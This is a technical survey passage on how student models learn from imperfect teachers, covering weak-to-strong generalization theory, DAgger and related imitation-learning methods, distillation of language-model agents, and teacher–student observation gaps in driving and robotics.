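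Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the kind of mistake. In one experiment, they trained supervisors on only some of a mid-sized model's internal features for science questions. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

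They then combined the two, adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered to roughly that supervisor's accuracy but no further, as we would expect if only the random errors average out.

In another test, they flipped the correct labels of the longest questions until the error rate matched that of a real weak model. The large student picked up this mistake much faster than it picked up a weak model's natural errors. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly just by reading that sentence. The average recovery fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

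This last test changed only how easy the supervisor was to imitate. The student was as capable as before, and the supervisor's labels were no less accurate. The result is a problem for a student that learns from a rule-based controller, because a short rule such as "keep going at closed ramps" is easy to learn. Burns and colleagues worry similarly about human supervision, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say.

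### Later tests with flawed supervisors

Later experiments on other models show smaller, less dependable gains. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise Alibaba's Qwen-14B. Plain training recovered 46% of the gap on science questions, 21% on a test of commonsense reading and only 4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

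The confidence loss raised the first two figures to 61% and 27%. On BoolQ, it made the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). The loss reinforces the student's own answers whether they are right or wrong. With a better supervisor, the loss recovered 33% of the gap on BoolQ.

Lang and colleagues instead train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When it probably does, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from an adjusted version of the supervisor's label. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this recovered 65%, 35% and 15% of the gap on the three tasks. The method needs ground truth from another dataset to teach the student to recognize when it knows an answer.

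*Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, training a small network on a model's internal activations to judge which weak labels to trust. It identifies confidently wrong labels as a particular danger when the new data differ from the old. Filtering by the supervisor's confidence cannot catch these labels. Burns and colleagues had earlier tried such filtering, keeping only the most confident labels, and it helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy.

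These experiments used the mistakes that small models happen to make. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a more deliberate kind of systematic error, where both the supervisor and the unlabelled data contain a misleading association, for example because one group of people is underrepresented. To repair this, it proposes training the student on the weak labels and then retraining it on the examples where it is most confident. This depends on the student being confident mainly where it is right, and a learned blind spot would undermine that.

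As with the closed ramps, adding more weak labels does not correct such errors. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), combining the labels with what the student learned earlier does not generally lead to the truth either if that knowledge is also biased.

### Why the student does better, and when it stops

Several theories explain why a student can outperform its teacher. Most of them rely on an obstacle that prevents the student from fully matching the teacher, which raises the question of what happens under each theory when that obstacle is removed.

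Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur introduced an explanation based on misfit in 2024. Misfit is how far the student's answers end up from the labels it trained on. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, summarise results of this type as

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon)$$

where *ε* is a leftover term that vanishes under ideal conditions. The original analysis assumes that the truth is within the student's reach and that any blend of two functions it can produce is also one it can produce. For the student in the projection example, the first assumption means *A* = 0, and the misfit is then exactly ‖*Qe*‖². As the student becomes able to fit everything, the misfit shrinks to zero and the guaranteed gain disappears.

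Misfit alone does not prove a gain. In Li and Cai's example with *u*, *z* and *v*, the misfit was 1 in both worlds, but the student gained 3 in one and lost 1 in the other. The guarantee failed because the student could not represent the truth.

Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions by averaging over many possible training runs. In their analysis, the ideal student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. In a worked example with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, a larger student comes closer to this ideal, while its misfit with its own teacher levels off above zero. Size helps in this example only because even a huge student does not copy its teacher exactly. The student averages away differences between one training run of the teacher and another, but not a mistake that all those teachers share.

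Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also study such penalties. They prove that a student can compensate for a teacher that fitted noise in its training data because its penalty was too weak. This benefit depends on the strength of the student's penalty and disappears if that penalty is removed. They also describe a student that learns a task's easy features from its teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for hard features the teacher cannot capture. This is close to Burns and colleagues' explanation, and unlike the others it gives the student a source of information besides the teacher.

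Hunter Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan proposed in 2024 that students correct labels by comparing neighbours. Suppose the teacher mislabels one photograph of a closed ramp but correctly labels many that look nearly the same. A student that treats similar photographs alike cannot fit both answers, so it learns the more common one. If the teacher mislabels every photograph in the neighbourhood, the student has no correct labels nearby to learn from. A student flexible enough to treat each photograph separately would fit all the wrong labels, including the isolated ones.

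Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that a student can correct its teacher's errors during training and then lose that correction. Their artificial images contain an easy clue to the right label, a hard clue or both, just as a dog's face may be easier to recognise than its tail. The teacher can do no better than chance on images with only the hard clue, but it labels images with both clues well, and the student can learn the hard clue from enough of these. They prove that with abundant data the student can reach nearly zero error on the true labels while still disagreeing with some of its teacher's labels. When they kept training the student until it fitted all the teacher's labels, its error rose to about the teacher's level.

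This supports the view that early stopping protects the student. Medvedev and colleagues proved a version of it in 2025 for students that adjust only the weights on a fixed set of random features. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against excessive training. But early stopping works only if the student learns the truth before the mistakes, and the flipped labels on long questions show that a student can learn a simple mistake early.

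All these explanations give the student some advantage, such as more capacity, a better penalty or training that stops at the right time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student doesn't need one. Their teacher and student are identical linear models, trained with no penalty and no early stopping. The teacher learns from noisy ground truth, and the student then learns from the teacher's answers to *m* new inputs.

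If the number of examples *m* is smaller than the number of weights, many settings of the weights fit the teacher's answers perfectly, and the training rule picks the smallest, which leaves out part of what the teacher learned. The student can be more accurate than its teacher when *m* is large enough to keep most of what the teacher got right but small enough to leave out some of the teacher's noise. Once there are enough examples to fix every weight, the student is an exact copy.

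The noise in this example was random when the teacher learned from it. But a trained teacher gives the same answer to the same input every time, so for the student that noise has become a consistent error.

Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher. In some conditions, the gain still exists only for a limited range of *m*. In others, more examples help once the student passes a certain size. They also cite a large study of language models in which the gain faded after too many teacher-labelled examples, even though the student was much more capable than its teacher. Adding data to reduce random error may therefore also make the student more likely to learn the teacher's consistent errors.

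### Having the teacher estimate the student's errors

Limiting the student keeps out errors but also some of the truth. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) instead has the teacher predict how wrong the student currently is, and the student uses the prediction to correct itself.

The method needs a set of inputs *x* with ground-truth answers *y*, and a set of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the student will work. For squared error, each round goes as follows:

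1. Compute the student's error on every labelled example, *f*(*x*) − *y*.
2. Retrain the teacher to predict these errors from the inputs.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's error on the unlabelled inputs.
4. Subtract some or all of the estimated error from the student's answers there, and refit the student to the corrected answers.

The rounds continue until the student stops changing.

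Suppose the teacher's training method always recovers only 60% of any pattern, as a heavily penalised model might. If the right speed is 50 km/h, the teacher learns 30 km/h, and a student that matches its answers also learns 30 km/h, however many examples it gets.

Under the new method, the student starts at 0 and makes the full correction each time. It is 50 too low, but the teacher estimates the error at 30, so the student moves to 30. Now it is 20 too low, the teacher estimates 12, and the student moves to 42. The next round takes it to 46.8. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now applies to a shrinking error.

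Residual-as-teacher can compensate for a teacher that understates a pattern, but not for one that misses it entirely. If the teacher's method cannot represent what distinguishes closed ramps, it will estimate no error on them, and the student will never receive a correction.

Yamamoto and Wainwright study a family of smooth regression methods in which the teacher has a fixed bias. They prove that the error of a student that matches its teacher stays above a constant for any sample size, while the new method's error, with suitable tuning, shrinks at the best rate any method could achieve. They also compared the two approaches on one-dimensional curves, using three teachers that they had made too simple. The matching students tended to reproduce each teacher's distortions, while the new method progressively removed them. The new method also did better in experiments on photographs, where the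 labelled and unlabelled images came from different distributions.

Its requirements rule out some common handovers. The builder must be able to retrain the teacher on a new target, which is impossible with a fixed set of rules or a model the builder can only query. The builder also needs examples labelled with ground truth. These may come from a different mix of situations than the student will face, provided the right answer to any given input is the same in both. Where no labelled example resembles the new situation, the teacher's estimate of the student's error is a guess.

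## Situations the old controller never reached

A driver who keeps a car in the middle of its lane produces thousands of recorded steering commands from there and almost none from the lane's edge. A student trained on those records by behaviour cloning will still make small mistakes. If one moves the car half a metre to the right, the camera image differs slightly from anything in the training data, so the student is more likely to make another mistake, which moves the car further out. By the time the car reaches the verge, the student has no example of how to get back.

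The teacher's records don't show the recovery because it never needed to recover, so a more careful teacher leaves a larger gap. In the closed-ramp example, the student's answer didn't affect which scene came next. But when a student acts, it changes its own inputs, and one mistake can take it into situations unlike those in which its accuracy was measured. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, and they call the series of mistakes that follows compounding error.

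### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task

Suppose a task lasts *T* steps, and each step costs 1 if the car is off course and 0 if it isn't. In the situations that the teacher visits, the student disagrees with the teacher with probability *ε* per step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of what can happen. In the worst case the student's first mistake loses it for good. That mistake falls on step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1) and spoils the *T* − *t* + 1 steps that are left, so the expected extra cost is

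$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the fatal mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it causes to go wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a much smaller bound for a student whose error rate is *ε* in the situations that it reaches itself. Their proof imagines the student driving the first part of a trip and the teacher finishing it. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses at a single step. Write *Q*(*x*, *a*) for the cost of taking action *a* in situation *x* and then letting the teacher finish. Adding up the changes as the handover moves from the start of the trip to the end gives

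$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(x_t,a_t)-Q_t(x_t,a_t^*)\big]$$

where *J* is the expected cost of a whole trip, *x_t* is the situation the student has reached, *a_t* is its choice and *a_t*\* is the teacher's. The bracket is zero whenever the two agree. When they disagree, it is at most some number *u*, the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher drives from then on. The student's extra cost is therefore at most *uTε*.

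If the teacher can always recover at a cost of 1, *u* is 1. With an error of 0.001 per step:

| Expected extra cost | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bound for a cloned student, *T*²*ε* | 10 | 40 |
| The sum above, where the first mistake is fatal | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| Bound for a student corrected in its own situations, *Tε* | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The hundredfold difference in the first column is between two guarantees, and it slightly overstates the benefit of the correction. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in the student's own situations, which are more varied and include the verge. The smaller bound also depends on *u*. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the trip even with the teacher at the wheel, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to 10.

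Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of practice runs, no method can in the worst case avoid error that grows with the square of the task's length, even if the learned system can consult the old controller during those runs. In a situation that never came up in practice, the system has no data on what the controller would do or where each action leads.

However, cloning often does better than its bound. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used in 2010 to demonstrate the quadratic bound, a cloned student does as well as its teacher after one demonstration. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that with the logarithmic loss used to train language models, a longer task may do no harm in some settings.

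### Steering is harder to copy than braking

These bounds count a step as correct only if the student takes exactly the teacher's action. That makes sense for a choice between braking and not braking, but a steering angle can take any value, so the student is at least slightly wrong at almost every step.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look forgiving. They assume that the effect of any nudge fades exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the teacher is. The student has to be simple, meaning that its action changes smoothly with the situation and that any random noise in it is the same everywhere. For some of these systems, every method that learns only from recordings can end up with an error on the road of at least a constant times

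$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon,\; c\}$$

Here *ε* is the error that a good student could achieve in the teacher's situations, and *c* is a cap that depends on how sharply the student's actions may change. 1.05^*T* is about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds that the recordings don't distinguish well enough. The teacher's way of steering is stable in its own world but would be unstable in the other. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both, but that isn't imitation, and a student that does imitate risks destabilising whichever world it is in. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random control inputs gave larger errors than the learned students at first, but those errors did not build up, and random inputs ended with smaller errors than every student.

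Some common robotics techniques reduce the problem. In the same simulation, using a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise, helped, and committing to four or eight actions at a time before taking a new observation helped further. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough, which is a reason to record some trips that start at the edge of the lane. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error.

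### DAgger

The most direct repair is to let the student drive and have the teacher label the situations it gets into. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any student.
2. In round *i*, let the teacher choose each action with probability *β_i* and the current student choose it otherwise.
3. Drive one or more trips of *T* steps this way.
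4. For every situation on those trips, record the action the teacher would take, whoever was driving.
5. Add these records to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new student on the whole dataset, and go back to line 2.
7. After *N* rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

Usually *β* is 1 in the first round, which makes that round ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, *β* is 0 in every later round, so the teacher only provides labels.

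Line 5 matters because each new student changes which situations come up. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly *T* rounds, at least one student's error rate in the situations it encounters is close to the lowest rate any single student could achieve across all the situations collected. If no student of that design can match the teacher in all of those situations, some error will remain however many rounds are run.

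The first experiment in the DAgger paper used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and the student was a linear model that took 25 × 19 pixels as input. Each round of training added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. When the student learned only from laps the person drove, more laps did not help, because they were all alike and contained no recoveries. With an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it didn't fall at all.

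In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planning program that could simulate the consequences of every button press. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its examples never showed how to get unstuck, and the cloned student sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there. The DAgger students also got stuck, but they received labels for those situations and learned to jump. The best of them, trained with the teacher taking some of the actions in the early rounds, travelled 3,030 units on average through stages of about 4,250. When the student took every action after the first round, the average was slightly lower, at 2,980, perhaps because much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place.

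A robot experiment from September 2026 separates the value of training on situations the student encounters from the value of extra labels. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The arm often blocks its own camera. The teacher, which trained in simulation and sees every object at all times, succeeded in 96.7% of 511 simulated test scenes.

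| Where the labels came from | Labels | Success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Situations the teacher reached | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Situations the student reached | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Situations the teacher reached | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

All four students had the same number of training updates. Collecting four times as many labels in situations the teacher reached helped less than collecting the original number in situations the student reached. Most of DAgger's gain came early, with success reaching 87.1% after one round. On a physical robot, the final student succeeded in 90% of 40 trials, compared with 95% for the teacher.

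The cloned student used up its allowed moves in 18.0% of scenes and pushed something out of the workspace in 15.3%. After DAgger, these figures fell to 2.1% and 7.2%. The teacher never ran out of moves, and its only failures were objects pushed out, in 3.3% of scenes. DAgger therefore nearly eliminated the student's failures from running out of moves, and most of those that remained were the kind the teacher also had. Some of these may still have occurred because the student had to act without seeing everything the teacher saw.

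### What DAgger keeps

Both bounds add the student's extra errors to the teacher's own. Suppose the teacher is off course for 2 steps of a 100-step trip. The bound is then 2 + 10 = 12 steps for a cloned student and 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 for a student corrected in its own situations. Correction removes nearly all of the drift from the bound, so most of what remains comes from the teacher's own errors.

At a closed ramp, a DAgger student receives the label "go" because the teacher would drive in. Ten more rounds add more examples of closed ramps with the same label. If the student used to drift onto the verge before reaching the ramp, DAgger may make this blind spot more visible, because the student has learned to stay on the road and now reaches the ramp and drives in.

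DAgger also queries the teacher about situations the teacher never reaches itself. A rule set written for lane keeping returns a steering angle for any input, even when the car is sideways across the road, and nobody may ever have checked whether that angle helps. If the teacher cannot get the car back from there, *u* is large and the linear bound guarantees little. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) lists both requirements: a teacher that the builder can query and mistakes that are recoverable. The first requirement rules out a driver who has retired and left only recordings.

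The teacher's best action can also be a bad choice for the student. In an example from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, a robot with no sense of touch can copy a person in moving a peg close to a hole, but cannot insert the peg as the person would. A student like this will make some mistakes whatever it does, so it needs to learn which ones are serious. It can't learn that from a label that gives only the teacher's preferred action.

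### Scoring actions by the cost of finishing

AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, trains the student on measured penalties instead of the teacher's preferred actions. The student drives until a randomly chosen step, then tries an action. The teacher finishes the task, and the builder records the total penalty for the rest of the trip. Repeating this gives estimates of *Q*(*x*, *a*), and the student learns to choose actions with low estimates.

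AggreVaTe can correct an error that the teacher makes consistently. Suppose the teacher always takes a closed ramp and has to back out, so the rest of the trip takes 20 minutes. If the student drives past the ramp and the teacher takes over from there, the rest of the trip takes 5 minutes. DAgger would label the situation "take the ramp", while AggreVaTe would record 20 minutes for taking the ramp and 5 for driving past it. In the sum that Ross and colleagues used for their proof, the term for driving past is 5 − 20 = −15, and enough negative terms make the student better than its teacher.

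The improvement stops where it would require changing two of the teacher's decisions at once. Suppose the teacher goes straight at a junction and finishes the trip in 10 minutes. Turning left there and right at the next junction would take only 4 minutes, but the teacher always turns left at the second junction, which makes the trip 12 minutes. AggreVaTe compares 10 minutes for going straight with 12 for turning left, so the student goes straight and misses the 4-minute route.

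In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (2015), Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues address this with a method called LOLS (locally optimal learning to search). After the trial action, the teacher finishes some of the runs and the current student finishes the others. If the student has learned to turn right at the second junction and finishes half of the runs, the left turn averages 8 minutes and beats going straight. They prove that the student does well compared with both the teacher and any single-step change to its own behaviour, so it can outperform a poor teacher.

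The guarantee covers only single changes. A student that has not learned the second turn scores 12 minutes for turning left, whichever system finishes the drive, so it can keep taking the straight road indefinitely. Both methods also need a safe way to try bad actions and a cost that includes what the builder cares about. If the recorded cost is travel time and a closed ramp is quick, the student learns to take the ramp.

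### Language-model agents that drift

An agent that fixes software may take dozens of turns, reading files and running commands. Its input at each turn is everything that has happened so far, including its own earlier reasoning, so a student that writes differently from its teacher is in an unfamiliar situation even if it has changed no files.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let a student begin each task and switched to the teacher at a random turn within roughly the first 30. The teacher saw the history but had no indication that another model had written it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the teacher then found and fixed it. The student trained only on the teacher's turns. Compared with training on complete teacher runs, this raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench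 Verified, a set of real software problems, by 14% in relative terms for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion one. The smaller student's teacher was SWE-agent-LM-32B, which had itself learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so errors may have passed from Claude to the teacher and then to the student.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. The student and teacher took turns at random, with the teacher's share shrinking over time, and the teacher labelled every turn. These are their results on SWE-bench Verified:

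| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Distillation on the student's own text, token by token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with random turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

AggreVaTe can correct the teacher because it compares costs. Li and colleagues call the third method "AggreVaTe-style", but it copies the teacher's actions without comparing costs.

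In situations the smaller student had reached, the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's fell to about 0.10 under plain cloning, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, the gap stayed near 0.10. That is good evidence of less drift, but the gap only measures how closely the student matches the teacher, so the result would look just as good if the teacher were wrong.

### Checking the teacher's corrections

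DAgger trains on every label the teacher gives, right or wrong. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise it as strictly teacher-led and poorly suited to language-model agents, because it was designed for tasks such as controlling robots. In their method, SCoRe, the student first attempts the whole task. If it fails, the teacher finds the earliest mistake and rewrites that one step, and the student continues alone. The builder allows up to five corrections and keeps a correction only if the student goes on to complete the task.

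A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 46.1 on eight benchmarks of mathematics and fact-finding after training on corrected attempts, compared with 43.0 after cloning on the same number of tasks. The 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.1. The student surpassed the teacher only after further reinforcement learning, which raised its average to 52.3.

A run can complete its task and still contain bad steps. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose final code passed all the unit tests, but found that training on some of these still did serious damage. The worst were runs in which a model read files over and over, so the researchers also removed any run that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.

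Keeping only the teacher's successful continuations may not even raise accuracy, since a failed one can still contain several sensible steps. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares this filtering with keeping all continuations. Filtering changed accuracy by −0.25 percentage points on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and by +1.21 on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, but neither difference was statistically clear.

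The teacher's late steps in a continuation may be a bigger problem. In a version where the teacher took over only from failing students and the builder kept only successful continuations, dropping everything after the teacher's third step removed 1.6% of the training text on HotpotQA and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. The researchers suspect that long continuations often come from a struggling teacher, which makes its late steps poor examples. On a set of command-line tasks, a student trained with three teacher steps per continuation beat the best cloned student by 5.4 points at 83% lower teacher cost.

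Language models also make a labelling error that a traditional controller cannot. A controller returns only an action, but a language model writes an explanation too, which may mention the contents of a web page the agent never opened. A student trained on such labels would learn to make up observations. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a filter for web agents that removes labels referring to things the agent has not observed. The filter does not make the teacher more capable, and the teacher's ability still determines the minimum of the paper's error bound.

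Filters can only remove examples. If every correction the teacher offers at closed ramps fails, a success filter removes them all, and the student has no examples of closed ramps instead of wrong ones. Lyu and colleagues have some evidence that such a gap in coverage is easier to fix than an inherited error. They set aside 200 tasks that the student had failed even after repeated corrections. After training on corrected attempts at other tasks, the student solved 17.3% of the mathematics tasks and 20.4% of the search tasks in this set, and reinforcement learning raised these figures to 24.3% and 26.3%. Some of the gain could be luck on a second try, but when they inspected 50 tasks that became solvable after reinforcement learning, they attributed only 12% to unstable output. Most of the others involved a better strategy, such as checking an answer before submitting it.

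## When teacher and student see different things

DAgger doesn't change what the student can see. In the clutter experiment, the robot's arm still blocked the student's camera, while the teacher saw every object. A teacher that sees more than its student can be right every time and still train a student that fails.

Write *s* for the full situation and *o* for the part of it that the student observes. Many situations can produce the same *o*. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the ideal student learns

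$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\;\big|\;o\big]$$

When the student sees *o*, it gives action *a* the teacher's average probability for that action across all situations that look like *o*, weighted by how often each situation appears in training. The imitation gap is the resulting difference between student and teacher.

The same averaging removes a teacher's random errors, but here the labels vary because the teacher is responding to something real, so averaging them discards information.

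### A teacher that never has to search

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a corridor they call the lighthouse. Suppose it has 21 cells, numbered −10 to 10. The agent starts at 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there in 10 steps. The student sees only the cells next to it.

A sensible student would pick an end, walk until it could see that end, and turn around if the goal wasn't there. This takes 19 steps on average. But the teacher never searches, so its labels include no examples of searching. In every cell where the student can't see an end, half of the labels are "left" and half are "right", so the student learns to go each way with 50% probability. It wanders for an average of 81 steps before it sees an end, and needs an average of 91 steps in total.

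More data would only bring the student closer to 50%. Always taking the likelier action doesn't reliably help either. The two actions are tied, so chance differences in training decide which one the student favors in each cell, and a student that learned "right" in one cell and "left" in the next would go back and forth forever. The student didn't inherit these errors, because the teacher made none.

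In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher saw only as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further, although the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results.

Copying can also be worse than doing nothing. In another example, one of four doors has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One of these has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two have a reward of −2. The good door changes every time. The teacher knows which it is and opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to open one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never learns the combination that would earn it 1 every time.

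Language models face the same problem when the teacher has read the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. Working alone, it scored 30%, and its answers averaged 182.5 words such as "wait" and "maybe". With the solution in its prompt, it scored 98%, and that average fell to 8.8.

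They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all aided or all unaided, without showing it the solutions. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The aided answers were correct, but they rarely showed the model doubting a step and trying another. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students that saw only the question still wrote about "the given solution".

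*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the averaging rule for this kind of training and calculates the loss that no student can remove. This loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's choice and the hidden information, given what the student sees. In the middle of the lighthouse corridor it is one bit, because the teacher's two possible moves are equally likely given what the student sees, and knowing the goal's side would settle which one the teacher makes. A builder who has only the teacher's recorded actions may not recognise the problem from the loss, since a teacher that tossed a coin in each cell would produce the same cross-entropy.

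### A rule-based driver that saw too much

CARLA is a driving simulator that researchers use to train and test self-driving systems. A common teacher in CARLA is PDM-Lite, an open-source set of driving rules that reads the simulator's exact data. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024), PDM-Lite plans a detailed path, predicts where other road users will be for the next two seconds, and chooses a speed based on the vehicle ahead. It then simulates its own movement and sets the target speed to zero if it would hit another vehicle. The student has to drive the same way from camera images and laser scans.

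Zimmerlin and colleagues noticed that PDM-Lite slowed for pedestrians who were about to step out from behind a parked car, before they were clearly visible to the camera. In the student's camera images, PDM-Lite appeared to be braking for the parked car. They changed the rules so that PDM-Lite braked later and harder, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was now in plain view. Students trained on the new recordings, in which the reason for braking was visible, hit pedestrians about a quarter as often as before, while PDM-Lite's own rate did not change.

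When the teacher has information the student lacks, the training recordings can also miss situations the student will face. In one night-time failure, the student's headlights lit up a pedestrian only a few frames before the collision. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the teacher would have braked earlier, so the recordings contained no examples of a car still moving at speed with a pedestrian that close.

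*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader attempt to fit the teacher to the student, and describes three differences between them. The teacher sees things hidden from the student (visibility), knows speeds and positions exactly (uncertainty), and follows a detailed route while the student gets only the next target point (intent).

To reduce the visibility gap, a modified version of the teacher, PDM-Lite, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, allowing for weather and time of day. The student doesn't receive speed limits and only sometimes sees the signs, so the teacher also drives no faster than the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower.

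The revised teacher drives more cautiously to address the uncertainty gap. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when its exact calculations predict no collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

They recorded the same amount of driving with the restricted teacher, called LEAD, and trained the same student design on it. They closed the intent gap by changing the student instead of the teacher. The student network now receives the target point earlier in its processing and also receives the points before and after it. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, with a maximum of 100.

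| | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (about 150 m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student of PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point also enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The student improved by half on the long routes, although its teacher's score had not changed. LEAD completed 93% of the long routes and PDM-Lite 100%, so LEAD must have had fewer or milder infractions to reach the same score. The comparison changes both visibility and caution, so some of the student's gain may come from copying safer driving rather than from copying driving it could better understand.

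With more data and better sensors, the student reached 62 on the long routes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to behaviour cloning itself, including drift.

Averaging over what the student can't see isn't always harmful. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, studied students of a teacher that drove at only four target speeds: 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h. The students also chose speeds in between. For example, a student slowed down as it approached a green light that might turn red, because its training data contained both outcomes. A student had 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre when it used only the most likely speed, and 0.83 when it used the weighted average. An average of two speeds is often a cautious speed, but in the lighthouse example no action between left and right is useful.

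### Braking because the brake light is on

A student can also go wrong because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a student that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. When that student drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never starts braking. If the dashboard is covered, the student has to learn to brake in response to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

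The teacher's previous action is a similar clue. Suppose 1,000 frames of driving contain 10 separate stretches of braking. The teacher starts or stops braking only 20 times, so a student that always repeats the previous action would match 98% of the frames but never start to brake.

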